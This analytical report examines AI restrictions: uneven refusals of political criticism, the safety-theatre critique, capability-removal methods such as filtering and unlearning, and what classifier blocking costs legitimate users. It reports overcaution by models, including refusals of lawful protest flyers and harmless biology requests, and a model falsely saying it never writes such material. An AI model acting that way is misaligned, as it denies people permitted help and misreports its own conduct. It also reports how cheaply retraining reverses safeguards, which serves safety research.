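The researchers chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each place, they asked about a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government in general. There were seven prompts:

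- Two asked for criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick.
- Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, deserved support, or had given people good reasons to protest.
- Two concerned violence, and asked for an argument that violence against the target was justified or a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

The researchers sent each prompt five times and collected 13,524 responses. They wrote in English from an Australian internet address, so the restrictive laws did not apply to them. They also turned off the cloud providers' optional filters, which means the results describe the models and not the chatbots built on them.

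On average, the models refused 34% of requests to criticise authorities in the restrictive places and 14% in the permissive ones, but the models differed widely. Each figure below for a single model comes from at most 200 requests.

| Model | Refused criticism, permissive places | Refused criticism, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
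| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It refused every request for one against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand, and sometimes claimed that it never wrote such material about any political leader.

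The difference appeared only in the requests for criticism. Models refused 41% of the opinion questions for both groups of places, and more than 90% of the requests about violence. When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, and 57% of those answers mentioned risk in the reasoning. Advice about risk could be useful to a protester in Bangkok, but risk makes less sense as a reason to refuse a flyer to someone in Brisbane, where criticising the Thai king is legal.

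The study shows that some models treat criticism of repressive governments as more sensitive, but it doesn't show that restrictions on dangerous output are the cause. The Board couldn't determine the cause, and it warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable. Laws alone can't explain the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticize Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places, even though Taiwan strongly protects speech.

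Comparing the models gives the drift argument some support. The two that never refused political criticism, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, were also the least strict about violence, refusing 72% and 73% of violent requests. But Llama 4 Maverick refused 91% of violent requests and still wrote every piece of criticism aimed at the permissive governments, and GPT-5.2 was strict about violence while treating both groups of governments almost equally. Developers can apparently limit violent content without making a model more protective of dictators than of democratic leaders.

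Some political bias comes from training data rather than safety limits. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports on a study in *Nature* in which researchers further trained an older Llama model on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. Nearly 80% of the time, the retrained model's answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original's. A developer who dropped every refusal would still have this problem, and might need to filter the training data to fix it.

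The drift can also be reversed. Chatbots refused more than 40% of a set of controversial but lawful prompts in 2024 and about 25% a year later, according to the free-speech group FIRE. By October 2025, The Future of Free Speech found that outright refusals had become rare in its tests of eight models. The Oversight Board's higher refusal rates may reflect the kinds of text it requested. In the October tests, most models were more likely to write an abstract argument than a social media post, and in the Board's tests, most refused flyers more often than limericks. Models seem least likely to write text that could lead people to act, which is the text that matters most to a political campaign.

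This evidence is a good reason to write narrow rules and test them on political requests before release, but a weak reason to drop limits on help with weapons. A developer can correct a model that refuses to write flyers about Xi Jinping without training it to help enhance a pathogen.

### Safety theatre

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI object to trivial limits because they want serious ones to succeed. In their view, when a company blocks swear words or pictures of famous faces and calls this AI safety, users come to see safety as prudishness or a way to avoid lawsuits. Those users may then dismiss warnings about weapons or loss of control, and programmers who could have helped with safety research may work around safety measures instead. Critics call such limits safety theatre, comparing them to conspicuous cleaning during the COVID-19 pandemic that did little to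 stop infection and reduced public trust in health authorities.

Critics also think that filters can hide problems. A filter that catches a model's worst outputs makes the product look safe, although the model can still produce them. Filters also often respond to words rather than harm. On social media, people get around them by inventing substitutes for forbidden words, and videos about sex education or war become harder to find.

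These critics accept some restrictions. They would rather have a developer leave sexual images out of the training data than refuse a user's request for one, because a refusal feels more like censorship. On this point they are closer to Casper than to Howard. But users are less likely to find out about a limit that never produces a refusal. The critics also want companies to say openly when they have set a limit to avoid legal trouble, and to use different words for preventing offence and preventing catastrophe.

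The evidence for the damage is thin. Most of it is irritated posts on social media, which can't show how many people distrust safety research or whether blocked swear words are the reason. People who celebrate image generators probably already know that someone can misuse them, so a crude filter may not mislead many of them about the risks. Some crude filters also prevent real abuse. Pranksters once got a bot that posted about remote work to make violent threats, which a simple check on its outputs could have stopped.

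The complaint about language is still fair, and the language would be easy to fix. OpenAI could describe its rule against erotica as a choice about the kind of product it sells, and keep the word "safety" for limits that prevent injury. Anthropic's original biology filter for Fable 5 is a harder case. The danger it addressed was real, but a student whose homework question triggered the filter had little reason to take it seriously.

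### Which restrictions the arguments reach

The four arguments vary a great deal in strength from one restriction to another.

| Restriction | Free expression | Concentration of power | Political drift | Safety theatre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing erotica to adults | Strong | Weak, since erotica gives nobody much power | Moderate, since the limit already concerns taste | Strong if the company calls it safety |
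| Refusing a flyer against a head of state | Strong | Moderate, since a few firms influence public debate | Strong | Strong |
| Giving exploit-writing only to vetted users | Weak for attacks, stronger for code as text | Strong | Weak unless the filter also catches opinion | Weak, since the danger is real |
| Removing help with enhancing pathogens | Weak | Weak if nobody keeps the capability | Weak | Weak |

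Concerns about free expression and concentration of power can apply to any restriction, although not equally. Concerns about political drift and safety theatre apply mainly to limits on opinion, taste and adult content, or to filters that catch such material by mistake.

The objection about concentration of power is the only one of the four that becomes stronger as the restricted capability becomes more valuable. A developer could answer most of the other objections by allowing erotica, satire and protest flyers, without changing its classifiers for cyberattacks and pathogens. Howard's objection would remain, because the developer would still have a more capable model than its customers.

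## Whether a capability can be removed, and whether it stays removed

Removing a dangerous capability from every version of a model would answer Howard's objection to unequal access, if developers can do it. Researchers have learned a good deal about whether this is possible since 2025. They have tried leaving the knowledge out of the training data, confining it to a part of the model that they later delete, and erasing it after training.

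To test whether removal worked, researchers usually train the model further on the removed subject and measure how quickly it catches up with an unrestricted model. Speed matters because even a model that never saw the subject can eventually catch up if it is trained on enough text. If the restricted model catches up much faster than that, the developer probably suppressed some of the knowledge instead of removing it. Speed also matters in practice for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further.

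Almost all of these experiments use small models, with harmless knowledge such as medicine or Spanish standing in for dangerous knowledge, partly because small models are too weak to have most dangerous capabilities. The results are better evidence of how the methods compare than of how any of them would work on a leading model.

### Leaving out whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter for hazardous biology that works on whole documents. To test it, they trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text, repeating some of the filtered text to keep the total the same.

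To test whether the filtered models lacked the knowledge, the researchers started from a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version of the test, in which they had to rate each answer without comparing it to the others. The researchers saw no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

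The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's processing of hazardous text, soon stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on unrelated text. A business that adapted such a model to its own documents could therefore undo the safeguard by accident. The filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge after the same test.

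300 million tokens is a small amount, about a twentieth of one percent of the text the model first learned from. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filter for less than $100 in computing costs. O'Brien and colleagues think the text would be harder to get than the computing. The research material they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. But nobody has measured how good the text has to be. Filtering is therefore probably a real obstacle for an amateur but a weak one for a laboratory with its own experts, which also has less need for the model.

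Filtering seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on text filtered for toxic content were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a small number of documents but needs no particular knowledge to be abusive. They also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping to make the right answers harder to learn. This did no better than filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

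### Leaving out single passages

Filtering out whole documents discards useful text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, more than half of what it flags is harmless. Hazardous passages also appear in documents that are mostly about something else, and models can learn from short fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from English pages that quoted a few French phrases.

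In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. To create example text with the medical tokens marked, they first used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can describe, such as one that responds to text about drugs. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They then marked neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to catch whole phrases.

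They used these examples to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. The classifier marked the medical tokens in the training data. In one version, the new model could read the marked tokens but did not learn to predict them. In a stricter version, a blank marker replaced them.

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology by filtering their training data. The models had from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With the stricter version of token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The model trained on token-filtered data did about as well as guessing on two medical exams. It did slightly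 worse in biology and not measurably worse in other subjects.

RMU, a standard unlearning method, disrupts a trained model's internal activity on a chosen subject. Restoring a model's medical ability through further training took 13 times as much text after the stricter token filter as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after the document filter.

Token filtering also partly addresses the worry, raised in the discussion of Casper's proposal, that an ignorant model couldn't recognise a dangerous question. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with the stricter token filter refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model filtered by document refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They think a model can easily distinguish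 subjects it was trained on from those it wasn't. But the filtered models had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so such a model could probably refuse a whole missing subject more reliably than only the most dangerous part of it.

Filtering depends on a good classifier. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added mistakes to the labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by discarding more text, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well.

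### Storing the knowledge in a part that developers can delete

Every filter misses some documents, and an ordinary model learns from whatever the filter missed. Shilov and colleagues try to limit the damage with selective gradient masking, a form of localised learning. A gradient is a set of numbers, one for each weight, from which the training algorithm works out how to adjust the weights after each batch of text. Masking means setting some of those numbers to zero. The method has five steps:

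1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the weights for the unwanted subject.
2. On text labelled as that subject, the algorithm masks the gradients of all the other weights, so that only the reserved part learns.
3. On text that is clearly about something else, the algorithm switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.
4. On text without a clear label, the whole model trains normally.
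5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and then removed its knowledge of biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. After the deletion, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, but it kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the more strictly filtered one. Its general knowledge declined slightly, about as much as if it had been trained with 5% less computation.

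Restoring biology to the masked model took 350 steps of further training, compared with 50 after RMU. The strictly filtered model also took 350 steps and the other filtered model took 325, so masking was about as durable as filtering, and it was more precise.

The method handles mislabelled data better than filtering does. When a filter misses a biology article, the model trains on it and weights throughout the model change. In the fourth step of this method, by the time the model trains on an unlabelled biology article, the reserved weights have already begun to specialise in biology. They contribute most to the model's predictions about biology text, so they also receive the largest adjustments. Much of what the model learns from the article therefore ends up in the weights that the developer will delete.

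Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a smaller model, with 64 million parameters, trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The leak also shrank as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These results are encouraging, but the models are tiny, and Spanish is much easier to separate from English than virology is from the rest of biology.

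Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took the idea closer to something a company could use. They added a separate module to a model with 800 million parameters for each of four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The developer can switch each module on or off when the model runs, so a single training run provides 16 combinations of subjects. A developer using filters would have to train five models to get the five combinations the researchers compared. The modular model removed and kept knowledge about as well as those five models did, and the results stayed close to those of filtering in tests of models with up to 5 billion parameters.

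When the researchers labelled only half of the data, the modules worked better than filtering. The modular model then predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an unrestricted model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for the filtered model. General language skill helps a model predict text on any subject, so the 60% figure does not necessarily mean that the removal failed.

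Under trusted access, a vetted virologist could use the model with the virology module on. The public version would not contain the module, so a jailbreak could not reach it. Roland and colleagues warn that the method would make training more complicated than leading developers may like. They also don't know whether the separation would survive post-training, which every chatbot goes through.

### Unlearning after training

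Developers can apply unlearning to a finished model, whereas filters and removable modules have to be in place before training starts. This makes unlearning attractive to anyone who can't afford to train a new model. The developer prepares a forget set of examples of the capability to remove, and a retain set of examples of what the model should keep.

The simplest method combines the two in one formula. Training normally lowers a model's loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts a text. Unlearning tries to keep the loss low on the retain set and make it high on the forget set, by adjusting the weights θ to minimise

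L(θ) = L_retain(θ) − λ × L_forget(θ)

Here λ is the weight the developer gives to forgetting relative to keeping. Suppose λ is 1 and the model starts with a loss of 2.0 on the retain set and 2.5 on the forget set, so the total is −0.5. If a change to the weights raises the retain loss to 2.1 and the forget loss to 6.0, the total falls to −3.9. The formula treats this as a large improvement, even though the change slightly damaged knowledge the developer wanted to keep. Because the forget loss has no upper limit, the total can keep falling while the damage grows. Some methods avoid this by aiming for a fixed target, such as making every possible next token equally likely on the forget set.

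A more basic problem is that the formula measures only the model's output. The developer wants to erase the knowledge from the weights, but the forget loss rises just as much if the knowledge stays there and is blocked from reaching the answer. Training tends to block the knowledge rather than erase it because blocking takes a smaller change to the weights.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model's outputs reveal little about whether a capability has been removed. They trained one model on English and Korean, and an identical one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. The bilingual model appeared to have unlearned Korean, but when both models were then trained on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only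 model. The same thing happened when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could do arithmetic.

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, suggest an explanation. Unlearning may leave the parts of the model that hold the knowledge dormant. Dormant parts don't affect the output, so the training algorithm can't identify them for removal during further unlearning. Their method regularly copies the model, trains the copy on the forget set to reactivate those parts, and uses the copy to calculate how to erase them from the original. It also discards any weight change that would raise the loss on the retain set.

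Sondej and colleagues tested the method on three models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, removing either the ability to write Python or knowledge of molecular biology. It did 40% better than TAR, an earlier method built to resist further training. Most of the improvement came from discarding the harmful changes. They don't claim to have settled whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to recover. Hundreds of their other experiments went worse. Nearly every method raised the forget loss, which measures the model's error on the material it is meant to forget, but further training usually lowered it again quickly.

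### Why a new model trained on an unlearned one forgets better

Lee and colleagues' experiment also suggested a remedy. They trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only model's outputs. It behaved like the other two, but it learned Korean as slowly as the English-only model did.

This technique is called distillation. It works here because the new model (the student) learns only from the outputs of the old model (the teacher). If the teacher has dormant Korean that never affects its outputs, the student can't learn it. A developer can therefore use a teacher in which ordinary unlearning has only suppressed the capability.

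The teacher has to suppress the capability well. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher produced by the best unlearning method solved 1.3% of multiplication and division problems and 80% of addition and subtraction problems. The teacher produced by RMU solved 6.8% and 62%. Its student resisted further training less well than the best method's student, but better than the RMU teacher itself.

Training a student from random weights costs nearly as much as training a new model, so Lee and colleagues looked for a cheaper version. They damaged the unlearned model's weights by mixing in random noise, and then repaired the damage by distillation:

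θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

In this formula, N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. The model is unchanged if α is 0 and becomes a fresh random model if α and β are both 1. More damage made the removal last longer but took more computation to repair. At its strongest, the method was as robust as perfect data filtering while using 60 to 80% of the computation, and it required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

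Those results come from models with about 100 million parameters. On Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, the method made hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to restore, but scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off on this model. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training, since they repaired the model with text amounting to 0.015% of its original training data. A large developer could use much more, which might avoid the loss, but nobody has published a test of this.

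### Unlearning while the model is still learning

The newest method combines filtering with the forgetting half of the unlearning formula. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the discarded documents. The ordinary steps repaired much of the damage this did to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

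They compared this with three alternatives on models with about 1 billion parameters. The table gives the rise in loss over an unfiltered model, so a developer wants low numbers in the first two columns and high numbers in the last two.

| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Further training needed to restore medicine, relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
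| Document filtering | −0.02 | 0.44 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Token filtering | 0.06 | 1.01 | 3.04 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.06 | 1.13 | 4.69 | 1.5 |
| Document filtering with negative examples | 0.01 | 0.59 | 4.09 | 20.4 |

Of the methods compared, RMU reduced the model's ability in medicine the most, but most of that effect disappeared early in further training. A developer who judged the methods only by test scores before release would have chosen RMU over a method whose effect lasted nearly 14 times as long.

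The last row is also surprising because the negative examples made medicine harder to learn than it would be for a model that had never seen the subject. The method therefore seems to make a model resistant to learning a subject as well as unfamiliar with it. Its advantage over document filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest.

Even so, further training quickly overcame every method in the comparison. The most durable model recovered after about 2 million tokens of medical text, or 0.01% of the amount used in its pretraining. That is far less than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but the two studies measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer expert questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested whether it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model, which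 it can probably do in part by picking up their style and vocabulary. The models also differed in size and subject. Durability figures are therefore useful for comparing methods within a study, but comparing them between studies is risky.

### Rebuilding what was removed

Siddiqui and colleagues worried that a model might infer the missing knowledge from the harmless facts that remain. The best measurement of this comes from protein models rather than language models. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. They then tested how well each model ranked mutations by their effect in laboratory experiments.

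The unfiltered models became much better at this for viral proteins as they got larger, improving by 0.196 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The filtered models improved by 0.071, about 36% as much, though that percentage is a rough estimate with a plausible range of 13% to 60%. Their training data contained no proteins labelled as viral, so they presumably learned general rules about proteins that also hold for viruses.

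The filtered models still developed part of the ability, but they fell further behind the unfiltered ones as both grew larger. The loss varied widely between virus families. Most of it was in the retroviruses, and filtering made almost no difference for some others. Restoring the lost performance cost only about $80 in computing, even for the largest model.

Language models follow the same pattern so far. Two studies, one by Rathi and Radford and one by Roland and colleagues, found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, up to 5 billion parameters in the larger study. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter missed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the emergence of unsafe capabilities from harmless data as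 an open question. It also cites a finding that one attempt at filtering did not work for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

The risk that a model will work out filtered information for itself depends on the subject. Filtering should hold up best for specialised facts, because a model can't deduce the result of an experiment that nobody has described to it. It should hold up worst for attack software, which relies on general programming skill, as Claude Opus 5's gains at writing exploits suggest. No published experiment has tested filtering on a model that reasons at length before it answers, which is the kind most likely to work out what was removed.

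### Reading what was removed

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well their filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. With a language model's help, they wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly without the summaries but well when the prompt included the right one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, points out that online search, which most chatbots now have, can also give filtered models the information they lack.

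Circuit breaking helped with this problem. Models that had it often failed to answer even when given the answer, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But every combination failed when the model was both trained further and given the documents.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the problem is less serious than it looks, because a person who can find the document could read it without the model's help. This is convincing for their test, in which they chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the summary, but less so for a task that requires finding dozens of technical papers, judging which are reliable and combining their methods. A capable model with a search tool could really help with that, even if it had learned none of the papers in training.

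A model's ability to read can be useful to a company that runs the model itself, because the company can let it consult a restricted library, as Dearnaley's idea implied and O'Brien and colleagues also suggest. The company can also monitor what the model looks up for users who don't have access to the library. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict or monitor lookups in this way.

### How the methods compare

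*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes changing pretraining data as an effective way to limit dual-use knowledge, but one that requires expensive, error-prone experiments that are slow to give results. Unlearning is less effective but easier to experiment with, since a developer can try it many times on the same model, and distillation falls between the two on both counts.

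Durability matters most for an open-weight release, which favours methods that keep the model from ever learning the subject. A company that keeps its weights secret can accept less durability, because its users can't retrain the model. It may care more about precision and about keeping a full version for vetted users, and removable modules offer both.

| Method | Cost | Precision | Durability under further training | Fitness for open-weight release |
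|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Under 1% of training computation for the filter, but any correction means more pretraining | Discards much harmless text, with little measured harm to general ability | Good compared with unlearning, but cheap to reverse for someone with suitable text | Good, and tested on the largest model |
| Token filtering | A small share of training computation, plus detailed labels | Better than document filtering, with some loss in neighbouring subjects | Better than document filtering | Good, but tested only on medicine in small models |
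| Filtering with negative examples | One extra training step in every 50 | Little general loss, some loss in neighbouring subjects | The best in a direct comparison, though still limited | Promising, but tested only on medicine in small models |
| Gradient masking and removable modules | About 5% more computation for masking, and a more complicated training run | Good, especially when labels are incomplete | About the same as filtering | Good, if the developer deletes the reserved part before release |
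| Unlearning alone | Low, with no new pretraining | Varies, with a risk of damage to other knowledge | Poor | Poor |
| Unlearning, then distillation | 60 to 80% of the computation for retraining, with very few labels | Good in small tests, but a loss of general knowledge in Gemma 2 | Close to filtering in small tests | Promising, especially for developers who already plan to distil a model |

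## What restrictions cost legitimate users

Researchers who remove a capability measure how much other knowledge the model loses with it. When a company keeps the capability and filters requests instead, legitimate users are affected when the filter catches their harmless requests. Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case, because Anthropic has published figures on its filters several times and outside testers have measured their effects.

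### What an average over sessions hides

When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model's classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It also said that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to a weaker model. Both statements can be true because biology makes up a small share of requests. Suppose biologists account for 40 of every 1,000 sessions, and the classifiers trigger in 38 of those and in 10 of the other 960. The classifiers would then trigger in 4.8% of all sessions but in 95% of biologists' sessions.

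The average could improve even if Fable 5 becomes no more helpful to biologists. Those who learn that it won't help them will probably switch to another model, and their sessions will then no longer be counted.

Independent tests found that the restrictions affected some benchmarks far more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice. The first score included the weaker model's answers to blocked questions, and the second counted every block as a failure. Between the two, Fable 5's score on the company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

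When a blocked request is answered by a fallback model, the user loses only the difference in quality between the two models' answers, so counting the block as a failure overstates the loss. That difference can still be large. In a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80% of the time.

In a test on Anthropic's own set of sensitive but harmless requests, Fable 5 refused 0.01% when used without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives a model). Anthropic ran the test without the classifiers it uses in production, so the figure excludes requests that those classifiers would block. The result shows that the model itself very rarely refuses a harmless request, and that nearly all of the blocking comes from the classifiers.

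### Checking the 42% figure

The blogger thezvi cites a much higher rate in the post *Claude Opus 5*. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 42% of requests on the FrontierBench benchmark, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 confirms both numbers, but they are shares of individual calls to the model, and an AI agent makes many calls per task. The classifiers intervened in 26% of task attempts for Fable 5 and 4% for Opus 5. The share of calls is probably higher because flagged text stays in the conversation, where it can trigger the classifiers again.

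FrontierBench's 74 tasks also lean more towards science and engineering than most programming work does. They include computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs, so someone building a website would probably see far fewer interruptions. Even so, a filter interrupted about a quarter of the attempts at these harmless test tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered its own classifiers on the same benchmark.

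Fable 5 scored 33.7% on FrontierBench and Opus 5 scored 44.4%, although Fable 5 costs twice as much. Some of that difference probably arose because the weaker Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 whenever a classifier fired. Opus 5 is also a newer model, so nobody can tell from these scores how much the classifiers lowered Fable 5's score.

### What the August update changed

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a more precise biology classifier for Fable 5. In the company's testing, the new version cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. People asking about symptoms, lab results or biology homework would see far fewer fallbacks, and doctors would get more help with clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to Opus 5.

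In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The difference matters because the overall figure depends on the mix of users. Suppose 90 of every 100 fallbacks at launch came from everyday questions and 10 from professional research. If the update prevented 85 of the everyday fallbacks and none of the research ones, total fallbacks would fall by 85%, but researchers would notice no change.

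Anthropic has also reduced blocking in cybersecurity. It expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. For Fable 5.1, it reported about 60% fewer interventions per session of Claude Code, its programming tool.

Life scientists have been slow to get access. In June, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers would get access to unfiltered biology capabilities within weeks. In August, it acknowledged in *Claude accelerates protein design* that its most capable model still blocked life science research. By September, it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme, but only organisations in the United States could use Mythos 5.1. Its successor, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is also limited to vetted organisations.

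OpenAI has a similar programme for life scientists, open to selected institutions that have service agreements with it. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". An independent scientist or a small laboratory without such an agreement would still face that friction.

### Smaller costs that add up

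Anthropic charges Fable 5 users for requests that its biology classifier blocks before any answer appears, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and says that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. But that rate excludes dual-use work, so it could be very low even if a vaccine researcher repeatedly paid for blocked requests.

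A user can also trigger a block without asking about a restricted subject. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including attached files and search results. If a lawyer attaches a toxicology report to a question about an insurance claim, a weaker model might answer it. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back.

Blocks do the most damage in automated work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) notes that when software chains several steps of protein design together, a refusal at one step stops the whole process. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of steps at random, a 20-step process has a 64% chance of being interrupted. At 0.75%, the chance is 14%. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 can set up an automatic fallback. Without one, a blocked request returns no answer.

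### A million biology requests

A filter can be accurate by most standards and still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 biology requests, of which 100 are harmful. If its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will block 99 harmful requests and 49,995 harmless ones.

Suppose a classifier blocks 99 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of 999,900 harmless ones, or 49,995. About one blocked request in 500 is harmful. A company that suspended every account the classifier flagged would therefore punish hundreds of innocent people for each one who meant harm.

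Now suppose the company loosens the classifier so that wrong flags fall by 85%, as they did in Anthropic's August update, and the share of harmful requests caught drops to 95%.

| | Strict setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | 5% | 0.75% |
| Harmful requests blocked | 99 | 95 |
| Harmful requests let through | 1 | 5 |
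| Harmless requests blocked | 49,995 | 7,499 |
| Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one blocked | 505 | 79 |

The looser setting wrongly blocks 42,496 fewer harmless requests than the stricter one but lets through 4 more harmful ones. The company therefore has to weigh each additional harmful answer against about 10,600 wrongly blocked requests.

These numbers are invented, and some are probably too low and others too high. Fable 5 launched with almost all of biology blocked, so its rate of wrong flags must have been far above 5%. If it had been 95%, the filter would have blocked 949,905 harmless requests, and an 85% cut would still have left about 142,000 blocked. But the August update may not have let any more harmful requests through, because Anthropic retrained the classifier as well as narrowing it. The company did not publish a catch rate, so outsiders can't calculate how the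 change affected safety.

### What would justify either setting

The strict setting is worth using if one more harmful answer would do more damage, on average, than 10,600 wrong blocks. That depends on how much harm a wrong block does, how much damage an attack would do, and how much the model's answer raises the chance of an attack.

If a wrong block wastes two minutes of someone's time because the fallback answer is nearly as good, 10,600 wrong blocks waste about 350 hours, worth roughly $18,000 at $50 an hour. If a biological attack would do $10 billion of damage, the strict setting saves more than it costs when each extra harmful answer would raise the chance of an attack by more than about 1 in 565,000.

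If a wrong block instead takes up four hours of a researcher's time, the total cost rises to about $2.1 million, and the strict setting makes sense only if each harmful answer increases the risk by more than about 1 in 4,700. The same classifier could therefore be reasonable for students but not for drug designers, which is a good argument for giving the two groups different settings.

Anthropic argued for strictness on the grounds that the possible harm could be catastrophic. Many people who send harmful requests couldn't carry out an attack whatever the model told them, so most of the expected damage comes from the few who could. Those few are likely to keep trying. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 10% chance of getting through at least once under the strict setting and a 40% chance under the looser one. But repeated attempts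 are easier to detect, so monitoring can partly compensate for a looser filter.

For cybersecurity, thezvi thought Opus 5's looser filter was "a great trade" for anyone who could accept 99% protection instead of 100%. That seems right for software flaws that defenders can repair, but less so for a pathogen, which nobody can recall once it has been released.

When a filter blocks a request, the quality of the fallback model affects how much the user loses, whether that user is a researcher blocked by mistake or an attacker blocked correctly. Opus 5 now answers the biology requests that Fable 5 blocks, so both lose less. A strict filter therefore makes most sense as a temporary measure when a new model is far ahead of the old one, as Fable 5 was at launch.

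### Over-refusal in other models

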